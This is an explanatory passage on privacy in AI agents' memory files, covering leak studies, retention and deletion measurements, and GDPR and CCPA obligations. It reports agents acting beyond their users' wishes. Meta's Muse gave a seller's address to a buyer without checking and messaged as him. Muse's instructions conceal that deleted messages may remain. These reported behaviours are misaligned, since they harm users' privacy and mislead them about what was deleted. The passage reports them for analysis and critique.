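The models also differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put unnecessary details into messages in 28% of runs, and Mistral Large in 96%. All five models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The leak detection seems fairly sound, since an expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and confirmed 94. Another language model had to find most of the leaks because 82% were paraphrases, which supports the finding by Huang and colleagues that exact matching is not enough.

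A smaller part of the study comes closer to measuring disclosure to outsiders. The researchers checked what the agents sent to external tools in 100 tasks with each model, and found unnecessary private details in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. The tools were simulated, so no real company received the data, but the same requests to a real booking service or search engine would have sent it outside the system.

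For Dana, a plan that several agents can read would work much like the shared memory in AgentLeak. This is an inference, because the study didn't include plan files.

### Facts that reach the wrong person without an attack

The email to Tom involved no malicious tool or website. Gao and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent books a medical appointment and passes health conditions from its memory to the booking service without the user's explicit consent. In Yang and colleagues' MemJoin test, models also revealed secrets unprompted while writing ordinary messages.

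These cases are hard to prevent because the same fact can be appropriate in one message and harmful in another. El Yagoubi and colleagues base their definition of privacy on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Dana expects the cardiology clinic to know about her appointment and expects Tom not to. A list of forbidden words wouldn't solve this, because the agent needs the word "cardiology" when it writes to the clinic.

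Meta's Muse made this judgement alone in a widely reported incident in late September 2026. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reported that within a day, a buyer turned up outside his home late at night. Muse had agreed to a pickup and given the buyer Robb's address. Robb knew nothing about the arrangement, but when the buyer arrived, Muse sent a message from his account saying "Yep, I'm here!"

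The buyer had asked where to collect the keyboard, as any buyer would, and hadn't tricked the agent. An updated Associated Press story, KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, traced the address to a template that Robb had written for Muse's replies to buyers, rather than to Muse's memory, even though Muse records a lot about its users. Robb had shared the template through his Marketplace profile and had given Muse "always allow" permission when he first connected it.

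The incident is therefore evidence of unprompted disclosure by an agent, but not of a leak from a memory file. Robb had supplied the address for use with buyers, so Muse arguably sent it to the right sort of person. But he hadn't expected Muse to accept an offer and reveal where he lived without checking with him first. Muse also wrongly suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum price for another item. Meta acknowledged the pricing error to the Associated Press.

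A note in a plan file can include even less guidance than Robb's template, which at least had a clear audience. Dana's line about 11 February includes a date, a medical speciality and a possible follow-up, but nothing about who is allowed to know them.

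## How long the files last and what deletion removes

Dana no longer needs the note about her cardiology appointment after 11 February, but the agent has no instruction to remove it. How long the note lasts depends on which file it is in and how many other files contain a copy by then. Agent makers publish the expiry rules for their own files. It is harder to find out what remains after a user deletes something, and most of the measurements date from 2026.

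### Default lifetimes

Claude Code automatically deletes old session data after 30 days by default, and users can change this limit to any number of days, with a minimum of one. The table combines Anthropic's current rules with the more detailed lists in the July 2026 edition of its manual. The entries for plan files, task lists and typed prompts come from that edition.

| Data on the user's computer | Default lifetime |
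|---|---|
| Conversation log of a terminal session | 30 days |
| Conversation log of a session started or last continued in the Claude desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work | No limit |
| Plan files and task lists | 30 days |
| Copies of files from before Claude edited them | 30 days |
| Scratchpad | As long as the session's log, unless the operating system clears it sooner |
| Main memory files | Until someone deletes them |
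| Subagents' memory files | Until someone deletes them |
| History of typed prompts | Until someone deletes it |

The 30 days are a minimum, because Claude Code deletes old files when it starts up. If Dana doesn't open the program for three months, her old logs stay on the laptop all that time. Claude Code also pauses the cleanup when it can't safely work out which limit applies, for example because it can't read a settings file.

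Users can easily trigger the exception for desktop sessions by accident. If Dana starts planning her move in the terminal and continues the same session in the desktop app, the log and its scratchpad no longer have an expiry date. Users can set a separate limit for desktop logs. An employer that sets the cleanup period centrally also cancels the exception, so Dana's employer could shorten the time her records are kept.

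Chronicle, the screen-reading feature that OpenAI has since replaced, also kept its notes longer than the screen captures they were made from. While it was running, it deleted captures after six hours, but the notes had no expiry date. OpenAI told users who wanted Codex to forget something to delete the file or edit out the text. Computer History similarly keeps recorded events for up to 48 hours and has no published limit for its notes.

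This is sensible because raw logs and screenshots take up space and soon lose their value, whereas a memory file is only useful if it lasts. But Dana could also use the log to check the agent's notes. After 30 days she can no longer show that waiting for the bonus was the agent's idea, or that she had once considered staying. If the agent copied "give notice after the bonus arrives" into a memory file, that line may be the only record left.

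### The last copy decides

A fact about Dana survives until the last copy of it expires. If the software last wrote copy *i* on day *t*ᵢ and keeps it for *r*ᵢ days, the fact survives until day

*T* = max(*t*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ)

where the maximum is over all the copies. One copy with no expiry date makes *T* infinite, however quickly the others disappear. Each rewrite also restarts the clock for that copy, because it raises *t*ᵢ.

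This example traces the fact that Dana is joining Varley, starting when she first asks for help on 1 December. It assumes that she uses terminal sessions and that Claude Code counts a file's age from its last change.

| Day | What happens | Copies on the laptop afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (1 December) | The agent writes a plan file and a memory file, and Claude Code logs the session | First log and plan (both until day 30), memory file (no limit) |
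| 20 (21 December) | In a new session, the agent opens the plan and ticks off the lawyer's appointment | First log (until day 30), plan and second log (both until day 50), memory file |
| 30 (31 December) | The first log expires | Plan, second log, memory file |
| 50 (20 January) | The plan and second log expire | Memory file |
| 60 (30 January) | Dana asks for a resignation letter, and the agent opens the memory file | Third log (until day 90), memory file |
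| 90 (1 March) | The third log expires, and Dana starts at Varley | Memory file |

Ticking one box in the plan on day 20 restarted the file's 30-day retention period, so the whole plan was kept until day 50 instead of day 30, including the lines the agent didn't change. The fact would have been deleted with the plan, but it was also in a memory file, which has no expiry date.

On day 60 the agent only read the memory file, but this put the file's text into the context window and therefore into the third log. If Dana had deleted the memory file that evening, that log would still have held the fact until day 90. Each time an agent reads a note, it adds another copy to a log, where the copy stays for 30 days.

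The last row may also be wrong, because Dana has probably handed her laptop back by 1 March. If nobody starts Claude Code in her account after that, the cleanup doesn't run, and her former employer has both the third log and the memory file.

The example leaves out copies on other companies' servers. If a consumer lets Anthropic train on their data, Anthropic's copy alone could last five years.

### What deletion has to reach

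Deleting `job-change.md` removes one copy of the fact. To remove it completely, Dana would have to delete the fact from every place the agent or another program has saved it.

| Kind of copy | Where it might be in Dana's case | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every session in which the agent wrote or opened the note | Deleting each log, or waiting for it to expire |
| Notes | The plan, the scratchpad and a subagent's memory | Deleting or editing each file |
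| Summaries of notes | The index line in `MEMORY.md`, or the merged summary that Codex makes | A separate edit, because the summary is a different text |
| Search indexes | The embeddings that OpenClaw makes from notes | Updating or rebuilding the index |
| Backups | A copy of her home folder from any earlier date | Deleting old backups, or waiting for them to expire |
| Repository history | Any version of a subagent's notes that someone committed | Rewriting the history, and asking everyone with a copy to do the same |
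| Other agents' copies | Notes that OpenClaw imported from Claude Code | Deleting them again in the other agent |

These copies don't normally carry a link back to the original. If the agent wrote "employer not told" into an index on 1 December, neither the file system nor the backup program records that the line came from the topic file. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of memory systems, describes the same problem in more complex designs, where a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the system has removed the conversation that supported it. How reliably systems trace such dependencies is still an open question, according to the survey.

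The survey also distinguishes forgetting from deletion. A system forgets when it makes a memory less detailed or less likely to come up but keeps some version of it in storage. ScrapMem, for example, gradually lowers the resolution of its older pages of memories. The survey defines deletion broadly, as a change in what remains stored, active or recoverable, so a system can delete a memory in this sense without erasing the data. Kumiho, the survey's example, leaves outdated memories out of normal searches but keeps every earlier version so that people can audit how its knowledge changed.

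*Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) also uses "forgetting" for a process that keeps the data. The agent replaces bulky tool results with short notes and moves the exact originals to an archive, where it can recover them. In one debugging job, this cut the final context from about 912,000 tokens to 232,000. The method saves money and space, as Franke intended. But if Dana's agent reported that it had "forgotten" her contract in this way, all forty pages would still exist in the archive.

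### What Claude Code's purge command removes

The `claude purge` command deletes the data Claude Code holds for one project. It first lists everything it will delete and asks the user to confirm. It can also go through the list one item at a time.

| Data | After a purge |
|---|---|
| Conversation logs and main memory | Gone |
| Task lists, debugging logs and copies of edited files | Gone |
| The project's lines in the history of typed prompts | Gone |
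| Plan files | Not among the listed deletions, so they stay until the 30-day cleanup |
| Scratchpads | Stay until the user or the operating system deletes them |
| Subagents' separate memory folders | Not among the listed deletions |
| Backups of Claude Code's main settings file | Stay until the 30-day cleanup |
| Diagnostic snapshots of the running program | Stay until the user deletes them |

For Dana, the plan file is the most important thing the purge misses. She could purge the project, see a long list of deletions and reasonably assume that the plan was gone too, while the words "manager does not know yet" stayed in another folder for up to a month. The purge probably misses the plan because Claude Code keeps plans in one shared folder rather than under each project. She can delete them by hand, and Anthropic's July manual says that users lose nothing they would notice by doing so.

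If Dana does nothing, the cleanup deletes the scratchpad together with the session's log after 30 days. If she purges the project, the log is deleted at once but the scratchpad is not. According to Anthropic, it remains until she deletes it or the operating system clears its temporary files. Many systems do that on a restart, but a laptop that is only ever closed and reopened might go weeks without one.

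Diagnostic snapshots are rare because someone has to create one with a special command, usually while investigating a fault. But a snapshot contains the full conversation and any passwords the program was holding, and neither the purge nor the cleanup removes it.

The command also deletes the project's entire memory, even if the user wants to remove only one fact. Dana would lose the agent's notes on her writing style along with those on Varley. The command deletes only Claude Code's own data on that computer, so backups, repository history and anything another agent has imported would remain.

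### When the summary survives

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a system deletes the original text but misses a copy derived from it. They built a memory that could store a user's messages in full, as a list of key facts or as one-sentence summaries of each session. They then inserted invented secrets, such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829", into old conversations. A model can't guess a string like that, so if it repeats one, it must have found it in memory.

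They then deleted the secret and tried to get it back. They asked for it directly, asked the agent what it remembered about the user, and posed as a developer who needed a dump of its memory. Their measure, the Forgetting Residue Score, is the share of secrets the agent still repeats word for word after deletion. They calculated it separately for the original messages and the summaries and reported the worse of the two:

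*FRS* = max(*FRS* from originals, *FRS* from summaries)

A score of zero means no attempt recovered anything. These results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, when the memory stored key facts.

| What the system did | Secrets still recoverable |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| Removed the secret from the original messages only | 21% |
| Cleaned the originals and wrote new summaries from them | 0% |
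| Removed the secret from originals and summaries, and dropped any empty entries | 0% |
| Replaced the secret with "[REDACTED]" everywhere | 0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the secret was recoverable in 21% of cases before any deletion and in 22% after only the originals were deleted. The starting rate was low because the summaries had already dropped most of these random strings, so the first two rows rule out a success rate of about four in five for this method. Where a summary had kept the secret, deleting the original made no measurable difference.

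A real fact would probably survive more often than a meaningless code, because a summary should include "Dana is changing jobs in March" but has little need for the code. The zeros may also be too encouraging for a fact like hers. A simple search can find every occurrence of XQ7-VIOLET-3829, but Dana's move might appear in one note as "Varley", in another as "the new role" and in a third as a gap between paychecks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their exact matching can't detect paraphrases. They ran the deletion test on only 50 sets of conversations and didn't look for traces in embeddings or caches.

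The basic finding should apply to a folder of Markdown files, even though the researchers tested a searchable database. An index line summarizes a topic file, and deleting the file doesn't change the index.

### How a deleted note comes back

Deletion can also fail when the user removes a note but keeps the log it came from. Suppose Dana deletes `job-change.md` and the index line but keeps the conversation in which she planned the move. The next time she resumes that conversation, the facts are back in the context window, and Claude may write a note about the job change again. Unless something records that she deleted the note, the agent can't tell a memory she rejected from one it hasn't written yet.

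Codex's background process makes notes from old threads even if the user never resumes the conversation, so it can use a surviving thread to write another note.

TIME found that telling Meta's Muse to forget something doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user mentioned it. Muse's internal instructions bar it from mentioning that the "original messages may remain visible in the chat" and from presenting this as a failure to erase something, so a user who relies on Muse's account of the deletion may not know there is anything left to remove. TIME didn't test whether Muse's nightly analysis can pick up a forgotten fact again from a remaining message.

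#### Facts that can be worked out again

Deleting every message that states a fact may not stop an agent from inferring it. If Dana deletes each message that says she has a new job, the agent might still have her question about when Varley's health cover starts, a search for lawyers who handle non-compete clauses and a resignation letter dated 30 January.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, give a precise condition for when a deletion is complete. Let *D* be the messages that state the fact outright. Let each set *S* be a smallest combination of other messages that together imply it. A deletion *X* works only if

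*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S*.

The user has to delete every direct statement of the fact and at least one message from each combination that reveals it, but not everything related to it. If Dana deleted her question about health cover, combinations that depend on that question would no longer reveal the fact, but the lawyer search and the resignation letter together still could.

The researchers wrote 456 secrets into 15 invented conversations that averaged almost 2,900 messages each. A typical secret had eight supporting messages, which formed about sixteen combinations. The researchers tested five memory designs with four models and asked a multiple-choice question about each secret twice, once when the model had to rely on the system's own search and once when it was given every surviving record connected with the secret.

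After deletion of the direct statements and everything the system had derived from them, models that received the surviving records directly still answered 85–99% of questions correctly across all five memory designs. In the design that stored each message word for word, they got 96–99% right. When the models relied on that system's own search, deletion lowered their accuracy from 91–95% to 57–60%.

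Zhang and colleagues then let the system delete ten more messages per secret, although five well-chosen deletions would have been enough for any secret. When a model chose the ten from twenty candidates, 39–76% of the secrets could still be recovered. The main obstacle was that the search for candidates missed supporting messages that didn't resemble the deletion request, such as one about a dinner with a firm's owner when the secret was a confidential deal with that firm.

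These percentages may overstate how easily someone could recover a real secret, because the researchers planted the supporting messages, offered the model four possible answers and, in the second test, gave it the right records. A real secret may leave less evidence, and a snooping manager would have to find that evidence himself. But lucky guesses don't explain the results, because the model got none of the questions right without the memory or after the researchers removed all the evidence.

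#### Asking the agent to do it

Most people would ask the agent to forget something before looking for files. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested such requests on several memory systems and found that they almost never succeeded from start to finish. The best combination, the LangMem memory system with a DeepSeek model, completed 1.5% of requests, and most of the others completed none.

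Mem0, LightMem and SimpleMem retained information well but were poor at removing it. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem had the highest forgetting score among the memory systems (37.9 out of 100), but it scored only 20 for preserving information the user wanted to keep.

A model with the whole conversation in its context window and no separate memory did comparatively well. The researchers suggest that forgetting then becomes a matter of following an instruction, which recent models do reliably. That might satisfy Dana while she is the one talking to the agent, but it doesn't remove anything, because the text the model leaves out of its replies is still in its context window.

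### Five commercial agents after deletion

All of these experiments used memory systems that the researchers could inspect. In *FORGETMENOT*, published in November 2026, Jarin and colleagues tested finished products from the outside. They used only free accounts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, the Claude app and the companion chatbot Replika.

The researchers invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, including blood type, home address and criminal record. Automated accounts mentioned these attributes in conversation, and the researchers later questioned the agents about them. The study took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer revealed the right value, and its judgments matched human labels 99% of the time on a sample of 500.

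#### What they stored and what they showed

In some accounts, the attributes came up during ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email, with no request to remember anything. In others, the agent was asked for help with a pasted text that contained both the attributes and phrases such as "remember this". That can easily happen in practice, for example when someone pastes an email that says "remember, the surgery is on the 12th" and asks for a shorter version.

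The researchers deleted the chat history to see what was in the saved memory alone. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared in the memory list that the user can open, or if the agent revealed it when asked.

| Agent | Stored after ordinary conversations | Stored after pasted text | Visible in the memory list after ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 84.3% | 39.8% |
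| Replika | about 59% | about 47% | 38.6% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 65.1% | 0% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 44.6% | 0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 47.0% | 25.3% |

The totals for Replika follow from the averages that the researchers report.

Asking about specific attributes revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the 83 attributes than the memory lists showed, which is the study's headline gap of about 20%. The gap was over 30 points for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, about 10 for Replika and zero for Claude. A user who deletes every entry in the list may therefore leave a lot behind with some agents and little with others.

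Asking the agent what it remembers isn't a dependable check either. The share of attributes revealed was 19 points lower with the general question "What do you remember about me?" than with specific questions. In one example, Copilot denied knowing the user's date of birth when the researchers asked directly, then disclosed it in response to a differently worded prompt.

Pasted text increased storage in every agent except Replika. Storage rose most in Copilot, by 25 points, followed by Claude at 16 and Gemini at 11. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and legal names, after ordinary conversations, but it stored half of them after pasted text. The memory phrases may not explain the whole increase, because the pasted versions also put many attributes into a single message, while the ordinary conversations spread them over ten or more turns. Most agents also stored more after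 pasted text than after explicit requests to remember one attribute at a time, which suggests that the format matters too.

#### Copies sent by email

The researchers also gave Gemini access to email, with its full memory switched on. They counted a leak when an attribute that nobody had mentioned in the current session reached the recipient's inbox. This happened in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once. The leaked attributes included the user's home address, immigration status and medical history, but identifiers such as passport numbers mostly did not leak.

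The other four agents wouldn't send an email on their own, so this result can't be compared with theirs. The researchers also wrote the prompts to draw out the information, so 31.9% isn't the rate for everyday email. But even one such message matters a great deal for how long a fact lasts, because the recipient decides how long to keep the copy in their inbox, and none of Dana's delete buttons can remove it.

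#### What remained after deletion

Finally, the researchers deleted both the chat history and the saved memories through each product's controls, waited 48 hours and repeated their questions. The first four columns show how often the agents gave the right value when asked directly for an attribute. The last column averages the results from the direct questions and the more manipulative prompts.

| Agent | Ordinary conversations, memories kept | Ordinary conversations, all deleted | Pasted text, memories kept | Pasted text, all deleted | Average of all tests after deletion |
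|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

Gemini's option to delete all saved memories wasn't available during the test, so the researchers could delete only chat activity. Some of what remained may be data they couldn't delete.

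In Copilot, oddly, deletion removed almost nothing after ordinary conversations but nearly everything after pasted text, although the researchers used the same controls both times. If Copilot had been ignoring deletion requests, most of the data should have remained in both cases. Perhaps one deletion hadn't finished, or Microsoft changed something between the two runs. The researchers tested only two invented people per agent, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference.

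#### Retained data or good guesses

A correct answer after deletion may be a guess, so it doesn't prove that the agent kept the data. To guard against this, Jarin and colleagues gave their invented people unusual values and combinations, and labelled wrong answers separately from correct ones. Some of the details that ChatGPT revealed after deletion, including ulcerative colitis and an approved H-1B work visa, are very hard to explain as guesses.

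Other attributes have only a few plausible values. After the pasted-text test, ChatGPT's remaining disclosures were mainly about sexual orientation, relationship status, alcohol use and the user's household. An agent that guesses the user is single and drinks socially will often be right. The researchers don't report the obvious control, which is to put the same questions to a new account that never received the information and subtract its score.

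Claude and Gemini scored close to zero on direct questions after ordinary conversations, so the questions didn't reveal the answers. But these two agents may just guess less often than others. A companion app like Replika, which people use for conversation that feels personal, might guess more often.

Another possible explanation is that the 48-hour wait was too short for deletion to finish. The researchers chose to wait because providers say that deletions take time to spread through their systems. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's help pages, a memory summary can remain for 30 days after the chat behind it is deleted. If this second-hand account is right, some of what ChatGPT revealed could still have been awaiting deletion. Repeating the questions after five weeks would have shown whether the data was being deleted slowly or not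 at all.

The study is good evidence that at least some personal data was still in use two days after users had done everything the products allowed to remove it. It is weaker evidence for the exact rates. The 26.7% figure is best read as an upper estimate of what ChatGPT revealed from retained data when asked those direct questions.

This applies to agent files only with some care, because all five products keep their memories on company servers. Claude Code's memory folder is on Dana's laptop, where she can open it and see whether `job-change.md` is gone. If she used the career-planning app instead, she could, like the researchers, press delete, wait and ask the agent what it knows, but a denial wouldn't tell her whether the file still exists. Whether the developer has to erase the file on request is a legal question.

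## What data protection law requires of these files

If Dana lives in Madrid and asks the developer of the career-planning app to erase its notes about her, the GDPR normally requires the developer to do so. The obligation is less clear when it isn't obvious who is responsible for the file, or when the request comes from someone who appears in the notes but never used the agent. The GDPR applies in the European Union, and the United Kingdom has its own version. Neither mentions agents or memory files, but both cover information about any identifiable person, even if software wrote it.

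### Who answers for an agent file

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor, such as a hosting company, handles data on the controller's behalf. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats an agent as a tool that a controller has chosen, so the agent is neither a controller nor a processor. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) agrees, saying in its report on agents that organisations stay responsible for the processing however independently the software acts (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026).

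| Arrangement | Likely controller | Likely processor |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent with a consumer account, such as ChatGPT or Muse | The provider | Companies the provider hires, such as a hosting firm |
| Career-planning app with its own memory store | The app's developer | The model's provider and the hosting firm |
| Program on Dana's own computer, used privately | Nobody for the file on her disk, and usually the provider for text that reaches its servers | Companies the provider hires |

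These are only the likely roles, because they depend on who actually makes the decisions. If Dana's employer bought the hosted agent for its staff, the employer would usually be the controller and the provider its processor.

The AEPD suggests asking what the relationship would be if a person did the same job without an agent. When the career-planning app sends Dana's plan to a model to get the next step, the model's provider is working for the developer. When the agent books her cardiology appointment, the clinic becomes a controller in its own right, as it would if she had phoned. If the provider used her plan to train models for its own purposes, it would be a controller for that use and would need its own legal basis.

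### The household exemption and the employer's laptop

The GDPR doesn't apply to what an individual does in a "purely personal or household activity", so Dana can keep notes on her own job move and the people involved in it without telling them. The exemption doesn't cover companies that process data while providing the tools for such activities, so Anthropic still has duties for the text that reaches its servers.

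If Dana ran both the agent and the model on her own computer, no company would receive the notes and nobody would owe the recruiter at Varley anything under the GDPR. The law treats a paper diary the same way. The AEPD's guidance excludes domestic use, so it doesn't address whether the law should treat notes differently when an agent writes them.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the exemption doesn't cover publishing personal data on a website open to everyone, and the same reasoning would apply if Dana put her agent's notes in a public repository. A closer case is *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), about Jehovah's Witnesses who kept notes on the people they visited, without telling them, as memory aids for later visits. The notes included religious beliefs and family circumstances. The court found that preaching door to door reached beyond the members' private lives,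 so the exemption didn't apply. A self-employed recruiter whose agent keeps similar notes on candidates would be a controller too.

Dana probably keeps the exemption for her plan even though her employer manages the laptop, because her purpose is private. But her employer becomes a controller once it copies the folder into a backup or opens the plan for its own reasons. It then needs a legal basis and must have told staff about the monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect a man whose employer read his private messages on a work account. The Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring. The manager's administrator rights therefore don't necessarily entitle him to read the line about himself.

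If Dana uses the agent for her job, her employer is responsible for the agent's notes on colleagues and customers. The AEPD warns about staff who build their own agents outside company policy, which could leave an employer responsible for memory files it doesn't know exist.

### Purpose, necessity and time limits

Purpose limitation means that a controller has to state specific purposes for collecting data and can't later use it for something incompatible. "Helping you with anything" is barely a usable purpose, unlike "planning a career move." The ICO's *Tech futures* lists purposes that companies set too broadly, to make room for open-ended tasks, among the new risks of agents. A developer can't list every task, but it can keep notes about a job move out of a session about bread, and the AEPD recommends dividing memory by purpose, case and user. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* argues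 that agents combine data from so many services that it is nearly impossible to define purposes in advance, which seems too pessimistic for a file.

Data minimisation limits the data used to what is necessary for the purpose. The AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The agent could download the list, with everyone else's details, or ask the organiser about that one person. Dana's agent faces a similar choice with her calendar, where it needs only the date to keep her free on 11 February.

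The AEPD applies this test to each operation as well as to the task as a whole. This is awkward for a plan file because the agent usually loads the whole file for every step. Minimisation doesn't always require the shortest plan, though, since the line about Dana's manager also protects her.

Storage limitation means keeping data no longer than the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of days, but it requires controllers to choose defaults that limit how long they keep data. The career-planning app should probably delete the cardiology line soon after the appointment and the plan soon after Dana starts at Varley. A memory file with no expiry date isn't automatically unlawful, but its controller needs a reason for keeping each kind of fact and a routine for checking whether that reason still holds. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's council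 on AI and digital policy (CIANum) and its data protection authority (CNIL), warns that memories spread over several agents make retention harder to control.

### Health data and inferences

The GDPR prohibits processing health data and several other kinds of sensitive data unless a listed exception applies. For a consumer agent, the most realistic exception is the user's explicit consent. Dana's general "I agree" when she installed the app is a weak basis for a note the agent made months later from her calendar.

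In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that the stricter rules for sensitive data also cover facts that a reader can deduce, and that publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose sexual orientation. So removing the word "cardiology" from a file might not be enough, because a hospital's address next to a question about health cover could still count as health data. It's unclear how far this reasoning extends, since almost any detailed record of a person's life allows some deduction about health or beliefs.

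Inferences that aren't sensitive are still personal data if they relate to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the court held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, and that an examiner's comments on an exam were the candidate's personal data. An agent's note that "Dana worried about being sued" is therefore her personal data even though she never put it that way, and so is a false note that she is moving to another city.

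The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. CIANum and CNIL point out that a model's errors can spread through a system without warning to the user. The plan's line about giving notice after the bonus is arguably inaccurate because it presents the agent's suggestion as Dana's decision.

### Access, correction and erasure

People can ask a controller for a copy of the data it holds about them, and for details such as where the data came from, who has received it and how long the controller will keep it. The controller normally has a month to answer, or three for complex requests. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. A screen of memory entries doesn't meet that requirement if the company holds more data about the person, as Jarin and colleagues' audit suggests several companies do. The AEPD says an access request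 can also cover logs of users' prompts.

Correction works best for facts. If clause 14 of Dana's contract lasts six months but the agent's plan lists it as twelve, she can insist that the developer correct the plan. An agent's impression of her mood is harder to prove wrong, but if the record is incomplete, she can ask the developer to add her own statement to it.

Dana can demand erasure when the developer no longer needs the data, when she withdraws the consent it relied on, or when the processing was unlawful, among other grounds. The developer can refuse if, for example, it needs the data for a legal claim. If it has no such reason, it must erase every copy it controls in which she is identifiable, including summaries, even if derived copies are hard to find. It must also tell the companies it passed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

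CIANum and CNIL warn that people may not know which agent collected a fact, where it went or which controller to ask. The AEPD says controllers should design an agent's memory from the start so that they can meet all these requests.

### People in the notes who never used the agent

Tom, Dana's manager and the recruiter at Varley have the same rights against the career-planning app as Dana, but they are much less likely to learn that it exists. A controller that gets someone's data from another source normally has to inform that person within a month. It doesn't have to if informing them is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously undermine the purpose of the processing.

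EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of EU data protection authorities, accepts that a company collecting training data from the web may not have to inform each person individually. This applies only loosely to agent notes, because the developer of Dana's app may have Tom's email address in the same file and could easily write to him.

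The better argument for not telling Dana's manager that the app holds notes about him is her safety, because telling him would probably reveal her plan. An access request from him could also reveal it. Under the GDPR, a copy of his data must not harm the rights of others, so the developer could withhold the lines about her plan. But that exception covers only the copy, and he might guess the plan just from confirmation that a career-planning app holds data on him. Often the developer won't be able to find his data anyway, because the plan only calls him "manager".

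The developer also needs a legal basis for keeping data about the people Dana mentions. It can't realistically get consent from all of them, so it would have to rely on legitimate interests, which requires weighing its own and Dana's interests against theirs. That could justify keeping the recruiter's name and work address. Health data also requires an exception, and if Dana mentions that Tom is on medication, the developer has no obvious one that lets it keep a note of it. The pages that Muse writes about its users' contacts raise the same question on a larger scale.

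On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead regulator for many of the largest technology companies, published its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training*. It says that people who write to someone who has connected an agent to their messages are likely to be unaware of the agent. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through such agents and have now committed not to. The statement concerns training, so it leaves open what an agent may write about those people in its notes.

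### California's rules

Now suppose Dana lives in Sacramento. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives her rights to see, correct and delete personal information, but its scope differs from the GDPR's in ways that affect agent files.

| Question | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Controllers of any size, outside household use | For-profit businesses above thresholds for revenue or trade in data |
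| Are inferences covered? | Yes, if they relate to an identifiable person | Yes, if the business draws them to create a profile of the person |
| What can a person have deleted? | Data about them from any source, if a ground for erasure applies | Information the business collected from them, with exceptions |
| What about backups? | No general exemption | The business can wait until it restores or next uses the backup |

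California's CCPA is unusually explicit in covering inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes. Many memory files contain such inferences. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose them on request, even if the business generated them itself from public information.

The right to delete is narrower, because it covers only information collected "from" the consumer. Dana could have her own statements deleted, but it is less certain that she could have the agent's inferences deleted. Her manager would have a weaker claim, since the app's information about him came from Dana.

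Jarin and colleagues mention California's DROP platform, which lets residents send one deletion request to all registered data brokers. Brokers are companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. An agent company that doesn't sell its notes wouldn't be a broker, so DROP wouldn't cover Dana's memory file. The state privacy agency's new rules on automated decisions also fit poorly because they concern technology that replaces human judgement in significant decisions such as hiring.

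### What regulators have said, and how much it binds

The GDPR, the CCPA and the court rulings that interpret them are binding, while most of what regulators have published about agents is non-binding. A company that ignores those publications still takes a risk, because the same regulators investigate complaints.

According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the ICO said its January 2026 report was neither guidance nor a set of formal expectations. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes the French note as preliminary reflections. The AEPD's February guidance is the most detailed on memory. The AEPD's guide for the public, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, recommends choosing an assistant that lets users see and delete what it stores and infers about them. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reported the advice on 27 October.

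The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines on its data protection treaty. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the August draft warns of memory functions that keep conversations indefinitely and asks controllers to keep an inventory of every memory store. The draft also says that a system may process personal data in its intermediate steps even when none appears in the input or the final answer, a description that fits a scratchpad well. The draft says it adds no new obligations to the treaty, and the committee was due to adopt it in November.

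The EDPB has so far dealt with related subjects. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it promised to issue joint guidelines with the European Commission in 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law interact. CIANum and CNIL note that the AI Act has no specific rules for agents.

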